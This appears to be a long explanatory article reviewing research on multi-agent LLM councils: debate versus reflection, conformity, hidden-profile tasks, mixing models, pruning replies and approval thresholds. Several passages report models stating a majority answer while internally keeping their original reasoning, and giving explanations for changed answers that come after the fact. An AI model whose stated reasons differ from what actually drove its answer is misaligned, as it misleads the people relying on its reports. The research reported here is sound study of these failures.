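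The copies also didn't seem much better at joining a right majority than a wrong one. Among groups that split 2–1 and later became unanimous, 73% to 83% settled on the answer that two of the copies had started with. For Qwen and Gemma, that share was almost the same whether the final answer was right or wrong.

After twelve rounds of debate, 94% to 99% of the groups that had disagreed at the start were unanimous, compared with about 36% under reflection. On these initially disputed questions, three debating agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voices, so their agreement was little better as evidence than one agent's answer. Three reflecting agents were worth 1.70 to 2.10.

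### What changes a member's mind

Batra and colleagues also tested when a member decides to change its answer. They took replies in which a member had changed its answer, deleted all the reasoning, and made the member answer immediately after reading the others' replies. If its most probable answer was already the new answer, it had settled on the change before writing any reasoning.

| Changes already settled before the agent wrote any reasoning | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
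|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| Reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |

Two checks on Qwen support this reading. Replacing the agent's reasoning with the repeated sentence "Let me work through this carefully" left the gap between debate and reflection intact. Inserting reasoning about a different question reduced the gap from 43 points to 4.6, so the early answer was easy to disturb.

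Agents that decide early may still have taken the arguments into account. When Qwen saw only the others' reasoning, it moved about twice as far towards their answer as when it saw only the answer. A model processes an argument as it reads it, and may reach a conclusion before it writes anything. Its explanation for changing its mind may then come after the fact. A chair that asks members to justify their concessions can therefore check the arguments they give, but cannot rely on them as a record of what persuaded the members.

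A persona's title might also affect how much the others defer to it. Batra and colleagues introduced a peer as a tenured professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a strong or poor record on similar questions. Changing the record from poor to strong multiplied the odds that the model gave the peer's answer by about 1.8 on Qwen, 2.4 on Llama and 6.7 on Gemma. The professor's title multiplied them by 1.1, 1.0 and 2.2. On all three models, a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Calling a persona an expert therefore probably gives it little authority over the other personas on some models and a good deal on others.

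### Changes that have nothing to do with the others

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, show that a raw count of changed answers can be very misleading. Five copies of GPT-4o, again without personas, answered 4,900 multiple-choice exam questions. On 1,040 questions where they disagreed, each copy answered again under three conditions.

| What the copy saw before answering again | Changed its answer | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Accuracy of the vote, all questions |
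|---|---|---|---|
| Opening answers, for comparison | – | 36.9% | 76.2% |
| Nothing from the others | 37.0% | 42.2% | 77.4% |
| The others' answers | 46.9% | 44.5% | 77.2% |
| The others' answers and reasoning | 50.6% | 45.9% | 77.4% |

Over a third of the answers changed even when the personas had no other answers to copy. Without a reflection control, all of these changes could easily have looked like the result of peer pressure. The share of answers that changed varies a lot by model, from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus on the same set of exams.

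To isolate conformity, Hao and colleagues looked at the copies that had kept their answer when they reconsidered alone. Of these, 29.3% switched to another copy's answer after seeing the others' choices without any new arguments, which is conformity in the strict sense. These switches did slightly more good than harm, turning 349 wrong answers into right ones and 295 right answers into wrong ones. Another 316 replaced one wrong answer with another.

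The balance between corrections and new errors looks better still after adjusting for how many peers supported each copy's first answer. About 33% of the wrong copies that had at least one right peer adopted the right answer, while about 24% of the right copies adopted a wrong one. When the copies also saw reasoning, the figures were 40% and 32%. In seven other combinations of models and question sets, corrections were at least as common as new errors, but only the main experiment was large enough to make the difference statistically clear.

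A member can only adopt a right answer from a peer that has one. Of the copies that started with a wrong answer and kept it when alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer, and only 11% faced a majority that was right. Shared errors therefore limit what a debate can correct, even if members respond sensibly to one another.

Exchanging reasoning did not make the vote more accurate. Compared with reflection, full debate corrected 107 wrong group answers but made 107 right ones wrong, and it used 57% more tokens. Individual accuracy can rise without changing the vote, because the outcome is the same when a right answer goes from one supporter to two out of five, or from three to five.

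Wynn and colleagues found the opposite, that more agents switched from right to wrong than from wrong to right. The two results can be reconciled because the balance depends on how many agents start out right, as well as how often each group switches. Suppose 80 of 100 agents start with the right answer, and 10% of those and 30% of the others switch. The debate then loses eight right answers and gains six, even though agents that started wrong were three times as likely to switch. Hao and colleagues looked only at disputed questions, where most copies started wrong, so there were more answers to correct. Wynn and colleagues counted changes on all questions, used smaller models and had no reflection control.

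They also found that agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent had given it. Promising them a payoff for correct answers didn't prevent this.

Reasoning can make conformity worse because wrong answers come with arguments too. Hao and colleagues picked cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and showed the model one peer with a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64% of the time when it came alone and 87% of the time when it came with a plausible argument. Adding the argument raised the rate from 20% to 37% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 23% to 54% for Qwen3-Plus. These rates are much higher than in an ordinary debate because the researchers chose difficult cases, but they show that council members need to tell good arguments from bad ones as well as respond to them.

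### What remains of the original answer

A member that gives in to the others may still retain its original reasoning internally. Ni and Zou (2026) tested this in *Silent Dissent* with two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. The middle step, Spain, never appears in the conversation. The model first answered correctly alone, then read the same wrong answer, such as Rome, from three scripted peers and answered again.

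At that moment, the researchers read the model's internal numbers with a "Jacobian lens", a tool that translates them into the words the model is disposed to produce. They checked how often the original middle step was among the lens's top 100 tokens and subtracted the rate for an unrelated place. A score of 0 means no trace of the original step, and 1 would be the clearest possible trace. The table gives this score for agents that gave in. In the last two columns, the model couldn't see its own first answer.

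| Model | Gave in | Trace | Gave in, first answer hidden | Trace, first answer hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8% | 0.85 | 89% | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39% | 0.22 | 73% | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 25% | 0.24 | 36% | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 0.03 | 71% | 0.25 |

Three of the four models kept a clear trace of the step behind their original answer while stating the majority's answer. All four did when their first answer was hidden, so they must have worked the step out again from the question. Ni and Zou say that this does not show what a model believes. The agents also carried traces of the middle step behind their peers' answer.

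In the two Qwen models, the original step could still affect the answer. When the researchers artificially strengthened it, the original answer became the most likely one in 41% of attempts with one model and 19% with the other, compared with 8% and 9% when they strengthened an unrelated place. In Gemma and Llama, this had no effect. Using the lens to read members' answers would not obviously improve a council. In the first round of free debates, a vote on the answers members stated was at least as accurate as a vote on the answers the lens found.

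Leaving out a member's own previous answer from its prompt made Qwen3.5-4B eleven times as likely to give in to a wrong majority, although Llama gave in less often. For most models, including the answer is probably worth the few extra tokens.

### An older experiment with personas

In *Conformity, Confabulation, and Impersonation*, Baltaji, Hemmatian and Varshney (2024) put GPT-3.5 personas of different nationalities into groups of five to discuss international relations. Each persona answered a survey question privately before and after the discussion, so the researchers could see whether concessions made in the group persisted in the private answers.

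In debates where one persona started out alone against four, the dissenter had changed its private answer by the end 53% of the time. Members of the majority changed theirs 46% of the time, and personas in groups that had started unanimous changed theirs 29% of the time. Much of the change must have been instability rather than peer pressure, as with the GPT-4o copies that reconsidered alone.

The personas didn't always stay in character. In 3.1% of debate messages, an agent spoke as a nationality other than its own. After the debates, 15.6% of private opinions matched neither the persona's original opinion nor anything anyone had said. Both problems were rarer when the instructions asked for collaboration (0.3% and 8.9%), even though it was the debate instructions that told the personas to stand firm.

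The first speaker had an outsized influence on the group's decision. It also often changed its own view before anyone else had spoken, apparently because the prompt named the other participants. A blind round should therefore hide both who else is on the council and what they think. GPT-3.5 is old, and current models may well be better at keeping a role, but asking each persona again in private is still an easy way to check.

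### Questions without a correct answer

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) reports debates on 50 survey questions about politics and society, held by committees of two or three members. Some committees were three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some were three different GPT-5.6 models, and some combined Terra with Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines. The members had no personas, but before each turn they received an instruction to be friendly or hostile, or no instruction about tone.

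Tone strongly affected how much the members claimed to agree. Under friendly instructions, members reported strong agreement with the previous speaker in 71% to 96% of replies, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. A separate model's ratings of the text of the replies mostly matched these reports. But the members rarely changed their own answers to the survey questions, choosing the same option at the end of the debate as at the start in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons.

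One debate was about whether a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Inkling and Terra both completely disagreed with that claim from the beginning. Terra, instructed to be hostile, attacked two of Inkling's reasons: that university suits everyone, and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling accepted both corrections and rewrote its argument, but kept its answer. Such a revision is useful when a council's product is a written position, although it would not show up in a count of changed votes.

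Qian also secretly instructed some members to oppose the message they were answering. Members who received this opposition reported mild disagreement in 76% of their replies, up from 26%, but changed their option in only 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without it. The assigned opponents had this small effect on choices even though, unlike the Hegemon on some models, they did object.

Members did sometimes change their minds. When a member strongly agreed with a peer's objection to its view, it switched options every time in the committees of GPT-5.6 models and 55% of the time in the mixed committees, though each figure comes from at most 20 turns. In one such case, the peer had pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the member hadn't considered.

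These results seem to conflict with those of Batra and colleagues, whose Qwen debates raised unanimity by 37 points on moral trade-offs and 34 points on public policy, relative to reflection. The questions and models probably explain the difference. Batra and colleagues wrote dilemmas with two defensible options and ran small models at a high temperature, so copies often started on different sides. Qian's members reported strong agreement with most of what they read, even without a friendly instruction, so there was less disagreement for debate to remove. Debate seems to remove disagreement that arises by chance more easily than it changes a view that every member shares.

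### From plain copies to personas

Personas could make conformity weaker or stronger. A persona whose instruction includes opinions receives them again in every round, which should make it harder to sway, as Flechtner's personas were. But it may then resist good arguments as well as bad ones.

A persona that is only a job title gives the model much less to help it stay in character. Many personas are a single sentence, while the median prompt in Batra and colleagues' debates had 1,668 tokens even without a persona. By the second or third round, the other members' replies may well affect the next answer more than the persona does.

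None of these experiments compared debate with reflection for the same set of personas, but a designer can easily do so by repeating the later rounds without the other members' replies, on questions with known answers, and counting how many answers change and in which direction. If the answers change about as often and improve about as much when the personas don't read one another, the council can skip the debate and vote.

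Without such a test, it is safest to assume that agreement reached during a debate adds almost nothing to the agreement in the blind round. If four personas start split three to one and end unanimous, the chair should report the original split and the argument that supposedly won over the fourth.

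## What makes council members more independent

Agreement reached during a debate is weak evidence, so a council's value depends on how independent its members' first answers are and how much of that independence remains in later rounds. Designers have tried to make members more independent by separating their contexts, giving them different evidence, running them on different models, limiting what they read from one another, and telling them not to conform.

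### Separate contexts and a blind first round

In a blind first round, each member answers in a separate context, with nothing from the other members in its prompt. This adds no work, because the members have to write opening answers anyway.

The best evidence for having personas write alone before they talk concerns the variety of their ideas, not the correctness of their answers. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of personas discuss a research topic and write a proposal. Some groups followed the nominal group technique, a procedure for human meetings in which everyone writes down ideas alone before anyone speaks. Their ideas were clearly more varied at the start than those of groups that talked from the beginning, but the advantage was mainly limited to the early stages.

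Separate contexts preserve differences between members but can't create them. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 agents on the same model started building a computer game at the same time, and 18 of them named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In another, agents wrote short fiction on any subject they liked, and several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Agents in separate runs can't have copied one another, so having the same model and instructions was enough to produce the same title.

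### Different evidence

Members who all read the same documents can only disagree about how to interpret them. If they read different documents, one member may know a fact that proves the others wrong. This can happen even if they all share a prior, because the fact comes from outside the model. But the fact only helps if that member mentions it and the others take it seriously.

Psychologists use a task called a hidden profile to test whether groups pool what their members know. Suppose four people are choosing between two houses. All four know the same three advantages of house A, and each also knows one advantage of house B that nobody else knows. Each person sees three points for A and one for B, so everyone starts out favouring A. If they pooled what they know, they would count four points for B and three for A.

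Anthropic gave tasks of this kind to groups of four agents, who discussed and then voted on two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property. The facts that all the agents shared favoured the wrong option, while individual agents held the facts that should have decided the matter. Over 400 runs per model, groups on Claude Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85% of the time. Groups on the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from a coin toss. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups went wrong because they failed to combine their evidence, not because the models couldn't weigh it.

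*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) reports much the same result for 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks. Groups were right 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the information were right 80.7% of the time. Different prompting strategies and more communication did not solve the problem, and larger groups did worse. According to the paper, agents settle too early on the evidence they share because they don't consider what others might know but have not yet said.

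Private facts therefore help a council only if the members who hold them argue for them and the others listen. With most models, conversation evidently doesn't guarantee either, so a designer should probably rely on it less. Before the debate, each persona could list every fact in its documents that bears on the question, and the program could send the combined list to everyone. A member would then not have to realise that its own fact was decisive.

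If all the documents fit comfortably in one prompt, giving them to a single reader is simpler. Dividing them among the members makes more sense when there is too much for one reader, as with the grant proposals that a model reviewed better section by section, or when the members can look for evidence themselves.

In an Anthropic experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, choosing for themselves where to look and sharing a forum. Running on Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws. Separate agents that were each assigned a fixed section of code found 21, using about a quarter as many tokens. Only 12 flaws were on both lists. Roughly half of the 266 were outside the directories assigned to the separate agents, and within those directories the two methods used a similar number of tokens per flaw. Much of the difference therefore comes from where the agents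 searched. The task also made it easy to use what only one agent knew, because an arbiter could check each flaw separately and the agent that found it didn't have to persuade a majority first.

### Different models

Models from different companies share many mistakes, though usually fewer than copies of one model do. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, tested whether discussion helps such models more than it helps copies. They used three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite.

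Each model first answered alone. Then three of them entered a simulated chat room, where they tried to reach a consensus in at most ten rounds of messages, with a target length of about seven words per message. They did not see one another's opening answers and could learn them only from the chat. The researchers compared the group's consensus with the plain average of its three opening answers.

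In the first task, the models estimated how many small plastic disks were in a jar in each of 14 photographs. The true counts ranged from 38 to 589. For mixed groups, the average of the opening estimates had a squared error of 0.195 on a logarithmic scale, and the consensus had 0.164. This means the typical error fell from a factor of about 2.8 to a factor of about 2.5. Members that saw only the others' numbers, without a conversation, also improved on their opening estimates, but by less.

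Groups of three copies gained nothing from talking, whichever model they ran on. The data were about four to six times as likely if talking had no effect as they were if it had one, which is evidence that the effect is absent or very small.

| Task | Mixed groups: consensus against average | Three copies of one model | Best model's own answers against the mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disks in a jar | better | no gain | Gemini, better |
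| Judging conference papers | better | no gain | Claude, better |
| Spotting sabotage by an AI agent | better | not tested | Claude, no clear difference |
| Forecasting the 2026 World Cup | better | not tested | Gemini, better |

The copies had the same opportunity to reconsider, so reconsidering alone can't explain the gain in mixed groups. The members may have corrected one another's different mistakes, or the groups may have moved towards their best member. A plain average gives two-thirds of the weight to the two weaker models, so any group that moves towards the strongest one will beat that average. Three copies have no stronger member to move towards. The last column of the table fits this second explanation, because on three of the four tasks the best model answering alone was more accurate than the mixed groups.

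Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues reply that nobody could have known in advance which model would be best. Gemini led on the jars and the football but was the least accurate at spotting sabotage. When the best model is unknown, mixing models is a reasonable way to avoid a bad choice. But a designer with a few dozen similar questions with known answers can often find the best model by testing, and should do that first.

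Weak members can also lower a council's accuracy. In Estornell and Liu's ordinary debates on arithmetic, six copies of GPT-3.5 scored 88%. Replacing three of them with copies of Mistral, which scored only 13% alone, lowered the score to 56%.

The results for the mixed groups also call for caution because the study tested only one small model per company, so they may not hold for larger models or other combinations. It also ran the groups of copies on only 20 of the 100 conference papers. And the members were no longer independent after they had talked. In the sabotage task, 417 of 447 private ratings given after the discussion exactly matched the group's consensus, although the prompt allowed members to give any value.

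The researchers recovered some independence by running many groups separately. On the jars, the average of 12 groups' consensus estimates was much more accurate than the average of 36 individual estimates. A designer with a dozen members may therefore do better to split them into several small councils that don't read each other's output than to put them all in one large council, though the study only tested groups of three.

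### Roles and models on the same evidence

Models from different companies sometimes make the same mistakes. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared roles and models on 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. Every procedure received the same passages for each claim, some containing the fact-checkers' evidence and the rest taken from other claims. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, not enough information and conflicting evidence.

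Their council, which they call a Tribunal, is much stricter than a chat room:

1. An advocate and a challenger each propose findings, with quotations from the passages. Neither sees the other's reply.
2. A program checks that the quotations exist.
3. An auditor reads each quotation without knowing who proposed it or whether it is meant to support or refute the claim.
4. The program admits a finding only if the auditor reads it the same way as the proposer did, and derives the verdict from the admitted findings. If there are none, the Tribunal abstains, which counts as "not enough information".

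| Procedure | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Qwen 9B alone | 186 |
| Qwen 27B alone | 156 |
| Gemma 31B alone | 157 |
| Majority vote over five readings by Qwen 9B | 196 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 9B in every role | 164 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 27B in every role | 156 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 27B with a Gemma auditor | 164 |
| Tribunal, Qwen 27B with a Qwen 9B auditor | 161 |
| Tribunal, a different model family in each main role | 161 |

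The differences among the Tribunals are all small enough to be due to chance. Filling the roles with different models changed little because the auditor largely determined the result. Two Tribunals with the same auditor reached the same result on 85% to 95% of claims, even when their proposers differed. Two with the same proposers but auditors of different sizes did so on only 72% to 75%.

To find out whether an auditor from another family made different mistakes, Pavlíček and colleagues calculated the error consistency of pairs of procedures:

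κ = (c − e) / (1 − e)

Here c is the share of claims that both models get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected from their accuracies if their errors were unrelated. When the two models are equally accurate, κ equals the error correlation. Qwen 27B and Gemma 31B, which come from different companies, had a κ of 0.78. They are almost equally accurate, so by the effective-number formula the pair counts as only 1.12 independent voices. The two sizes of Qwen had a κ of 0.52, so on this task a different size made more difference than a different family.

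Two unrelated models can make the same mistake if they are strict in the same way. One claim named two men who threw bacon at a mosque and said that a court had sentenced them to eight months in prison. A passage in the packet described the attack and the sentences but did not name the men. Qwen 9B accepted this as support, as the fact-checkers had. The larger models, Qwen 27B and Gemma, both answered that there was not enough information. This shared strictness matters more here than either model's knowledge, and it was common enough that they gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims both got wrong.

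The Gemma auditor therefore added little. The Tribunal reached a verdict on some of the claims that Qwen 27B got wrong on its own. Those verdicts were wrong in 32 of 59 cases with a Gemma auditor and 24 of 52 with a Qwen 27B auditor. If anything, the auditor from the other family did worse, although the difference may be due to chance.

A less strict auditor helped more. When Pavlíček and colleagues let a Tribunal with 27B proposers and a 9B auditor override Qwen 27B's verdicts, correct verdicts rose from 156 to 186. This was the largest improvement of its kind in the study, and this Tribunal's errors were also the least like those of the judge it overrode (κ = 0.34). But Qwen 9B alone also reached 186 correct verdicts, in about a third of the time Qwen 27B needed for one reading. Independent errors are useful for correcting a poor judge, but choosing a better judge may work as well.

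The strictness may come partly from the prompt. The researchers developed it with the 9B model, and it called for evidence of the whole claim, an instruction the larger models may have followed more literally. They also ran all the models in compressed form with step-by-step reasoning switched off. A different prompt could change how often the larger models decide, and perhaps how similar their mistakes are. κ is worth measuring on a few hundred questions with known answers before adding a second model.

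### Restricting who reads whom

A program can also protect the members' differences by limiting what they read after the blind round. In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, groups on DeepSeek-V3 held 50 separate discussions on each of 20 research topics, and each discussion ended in one proposal. To measure how varied the proposals were, the researchers used the Vendi score:

V = exp(−Σ λ_i ln λ_i)

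The λ_i are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between proposals, divided by the number of proposals. Fifty identical proposals score 1, and fifty with nothing in common score 50. The score is an effective number of ideas, similar to the effective number of voices for votes. When five experts compared pairs of proposal sets, they agreed with the score 87% of the time.

Leaderless groups of junior researchers produced the most varied ideas, scoring 8.08. Teams of experts from different fields produced the least varied, scoring 4.65, and groups led by a senior expert were nearly as uniform. Chen and colleagues attribute the uniformity of the expert-led groups to authority, since junior personas may simply follow the expert. In a follow-up test where all members spoke as equals, senior personas produced more varied ideas than junior ones. The researchers conclude that expertise reduces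 variety when it comes with a hierarchy. A simpler explanation for the interdisciplinary teams' low score may be that they had to combine their fields, which perhaps led every team to the same broad themes.

Increasing a group from three to seven members raised the effective number of ideas only from about 3.1 to 3.3. Splitting a group into subgroups worked better and kept up more serious criticism in the second half of the discussion. But subgroups reduced variety on o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, though that comparison did not keep the personas constant.

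These scores compare the final proposals of separate discussions. A low score means that a council produces similar proposals each time it runs, which isn't quite the same as its members agreeing too readily. Varied proposals also aren't necessarily good. The interdisciplinary teams scored 8.50 out of 10 for quality and the junior groups 7.88, but DeepSeek-V3 both wrote and judged the proposals.

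*Group Perspective Matters* goes further and trains a controller to decide who reads whom. After each round, a program compares the members' conclusions and their reasoning, and gives each pair a similarity e_ij between 0 and 1. For a council of V members, it then calculates

b_ij = e_ij / S_i and u_i = V / S_i, where S_i = V + Σ_j e_ij

The paper describes b_ij as member *i*'s tendency to consult member *j*, and u_i as member *i*'s uncertainty. Suppose one of three members has a similarity of 0.9 to one peer and 0.5 to the other. Then S is 4.4, the two tendencies are 0.20 and 0.11, and the uncertainty is 0.68. A small neural network turns these numbers into a probability that each member reads each peer in the next round. A second network adjusts the temperature and a related sampling setting. Training rewards both networks when the debate ends with the right answer, and leaves the language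 model unchanged.

The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on four sets of maths problems and four sets of other questions. The numbers in brackets are tokens per question, in thousands. All three methods used the same personas.

| Method | Maths | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among the personas | 65.2% (4.5) | 68.2% (3.0) |
| Debate, everyone reads everyone | 65.3% (33.5) | 65.5% (24.3) |
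| Debate with the controller | 72.3% (10.9) | 73.7% (7.6) |

On harder maths problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 62.6% accuracy with the controller, compared with 49.3% in debate where every member reads every other member. Removing the part that selects peers lowered accuracy the most, more than removing the personas did. This is good evidence that what members read can matter more than which personas they play.

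However, the controller's only input is how similar the members are. If all three confidently give the same wrong answer, the numbers look the same as if they had all been right. Even perfect agreement leaves the "uncertainty" at 0.6. The method also needs training questions with known answers, and a council on workplace policy has no right answers to train on. The controller transferred from easy maths problems to harder ones, but that is little reason to expect it to transfer from maths to workplace policy.

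### Pruning and correcting the replies

Estornell and Liu proposed three simpler interventions that need no training and are applied between rounds. Diversity pruning keeps the replies that differ most from one another. Quality pruning keeps those closest in meaning to the question. In misconception refutation, a model lists the errors in a reply, refutes them and rewrites the reply with as few changes as possible.

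In their theory, the two kinds of pruning compare the concepts that a reply suggests to the model. Nobody can calculate these directly, so in practice a program compares embeddings. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) describes one way to do this. For quality, the program ranks the replies by their similarity to the question and keeps the top half, but never fewer replies than there are agents. For diversity, it repeatedly adds the reply farthest from those already chosen.

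The earlier example of four wrong replies and one right one shows why diversity pruning can work. On its own, the model gave the right concept odds of 3 to 1, but after reading all five replies it gave odds of 6 to 16. If the program keeps only the two most different replies, the model reads one right reply and one wrong one, which cancel out and leave the odds at 3 to 1.

But diversity pruning also discards a correct majority. With four right replies and one wrong one, the odds would be 24 to 1 without pruning and only 3 to 1 with it. Diversity pruning should therefore help when most members are wrong and hurt when most are right. Estornell and Liu's theorem covers only the favourable case, since it assumes that at least half of the members share a misconception. Quality pruning can remove an off-topic reply, but a wrong answer that stays on topic may look just as close to the question as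 a right one.

In experiments with six members and ten rounds, they combined all three interventions.

| Six copies of | Task | Ordinary debate | With the interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | School-level exam questions | 74% | 79% |
| GPT-3.5 | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 63% | 69% |
| Llama 3 | Arithmetic | 33% | 48% |
| Llama 3 | Yes-or-no questions | 78% | 78% |
| Mistral | Arithmetic | 19% | 18% |

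The interventions usually helped when combined, but some did harm when used alone. Again, there was no majority vote for comparison. Refutation adds model calls for every reply in every round, so part of the gain may come from extra checking rather than greater independence.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solo and Consistency*, reported that their own method of progressive pruning made debate more accurate than majority voting on several benchmarks. They say that earlier forms of debate lose to voting when both use the same amount of compute. If so, debate may work better when the debaters read less.

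### Instructions against conformity

The easiest intervention is to add a sentence such as "Do not change your answer just because others disagree", but it has the weakest support. Hidden-profile groups kept failing under different prompting strategies, and the models that rated sabotage nearly always repeated the consensus even with explicit permission to depart from it. Pavlíček and colleagues cite earlier research in which a judge that was shown a previous score moved towards it, even when told to ignore it. They therefore don't tell their auditor what a quotation is supposed to show, since leaving text out of a prompt is more reliable than asking a model to disregard it.

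Instructions to be sceptical can also make models dismiss correct information. In another experiment by Anthropic, an agent made decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have caught the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while that of Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. Telling the weaker models to trust others less might have helped here, but in a hidden profile it would make them even less likely to believe the one member with the decisive fact. Anthropic concludes that making a model more or less trusting overall can't fix both failures.

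A council needs members who trust a claim only as far as the evidence supports it. A practical first step is to require a quotation for each factual claim and have a program check it. This would catch the invented studies that personas on the ethics panel cited, but not a real quotation that proves nothing. One claim in the fact-checking study was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals. In a test with only unrelated passages, both proposers quoted a sentence about a prank website called React 365 to refute it, and the 9B auditor agreed. The program issued a verdict because the sentence was in the packet. The 27B auditor rejected the same quotation.

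### The conditions compared

The table separates changes in wording and answers from changes in errors, which matter most for a vote.

| Condition | What it changes | What it costs | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind first round | Keeps opening answers and ideas from influencing one another; leaves shared errors | No extra calls | Good for variety of ideas |
| Different evidence | Answers and errors, if members share their facts and use them | Preparing the documents; most groups do worse than one reader with everything | Strong that sharing often fails; weak on how to fix it |
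| Different models | Answers, and errors on some tasks | Access to several models; a weak member can lower accuracy | Moderate: gains on four tasks with small models, none clear in fact-checking |
| Flat groups and subgroups | Wording and ideas; effect on errors unknown | Possibly slightly lower quality | Moderate, mostly from one model |
| Trained control of who reads whom | Answers and errors after the blind round | Training questions with known answers; fewer tokens than full debate | Moderate: one study, several models |
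| Pruning and correcting replies | Answers and errors after the blind round | Embeddings, plus extra calls for corrections | Weak: old models and no comparison with a vote |
| Instructions not to conform | Mostly wording | One or two sentences | Weak, and mostly unfavourable |

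## Deciding which positions have survived

Making members more independent helps only if the council's rule for deciding which positions survive can keep a good minority answer. If three of four personas agree on a wrong answer and the fourth has the right one, the result depends on that rule.

| Rule | A position survives if | A lone dissenter who is right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | more than half of the members back it | loses, however good the argument |
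| Veto | no member blocks it | can stop the wrong answer, but can't get the right one adopted |
| Judge's verdict | a judge finds its case stronger | wins if the judge recognises the better argument |
| Formal argumentation | accepted arguments defeat every attack on it | wins if nobody can answer the objection, but loses to a bad answer that nobody rebuts |

How much this matters depends on how often lone dissenters are right. Suppose four members are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make errors independently. If they split three to one, the odds against the dissenter are (7/3)², or about 5 to 1, so following the majority makes sense. But if the members are personas of one model, the three may be repeating one opinion, and if so, an independent dissenter is as likely to be right as they are.

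### How many approvals to require

A majority vote and a veto are two settings of one rule, which accepts a proposal if at least *k* of *n* members approve it. When *k* equals *n*, any member can block a proposal. The table shows this rule applied to five members who err independently and each approve 80% of good proposals and 25% of bad ones.

| Approvals required | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted |
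|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.97% | 76% |
| 3 of 5 | 94% | 10% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 1.6% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.1% |

If the five members always vote alike, every row becomes 80% and 25%. Li and Hai prove that correlated errors weaken a unanimity rule's protection against bad proposals. A council of near-copies accepts about as many bad proposals as one member would, even if every member has a veto.

The best threshold also depends on which mistake is worse. Li and Hai define the loss as

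(share of good proposals rejected) + κ × (share of bad proposals accepted)

where κ is larger when bad proposals are more common or more costly to accept. In the table's example, a majority has the lowest loss when κ is 1 (0.16). When κ is 4, requiring four approvals out of five is better, with a loss of 0.33 compared with 0.47 for a majority and 0.68 for unanimity.

Li and Hai tested this on the votes of their 28 models, setting the thresholds on half of the items and measuring the loss on the other half. Thresholds that accounted for how bad each kind of mistake is, but assumed independent errors, cut the average loss by 13% compared with majority voting. Including the measured correlations increased the reduction to 16%. Most of the gain therefore came from weighing the mistakes, which a designer can do without measuring any correlations. For example, the expense-fraud council could require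 all four personas to approve a plan to report employees automatically, but only two to approve a plan to ask them first.

These thresholds give every member the same power. Giving one persona a veto makes the result depend heavily on that persona's error rate. A sceptic that rejects most good proposals, for example, would block them for the whole council. The sceptic in Ji's council had a veto, but could use it only when no two members agreed.

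### Making the members agree

Some councils have their members talk until enough of them agree. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) distinguishes three levels of consensus: more than 50% of members, more than 66%, and all of them. In a council of three, both of the lower levels require two members to agree. Alternatively, members can keep their different positions and vote at the end. Each member can vote for one answer, rank the answers, approve as many as they like, or divide 25 points among the answers.

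The evidence is mixed on whether consensus works better than voting or a judge. Kaesberg (2024), in *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, tested personas on Llama 3 models and found that consensus did better on tests of knowledge, while voting and a judge did better on tests of logic. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *L-MAD*, gave three expert personas 264 questions about whether a Japanese statute supports a given statement, and found that the better rule depends on the model.

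| Model | Debate to consensus | Debate, then vote | Vote over three samples, no debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 88.5% | 84.8% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.6% | 85.2% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.2% | 89.4% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.5% | 68.5% | 73.1% |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that larger models should seek consensus and smaller ones should vote. Two models of each size, with gaps of only two to four points, are weak evidence for that. On two of the four models, voting without debate beat both forms of debate, even though the samples were drawn at a temperature of 0.1 and so had little of the variety that helps voting.

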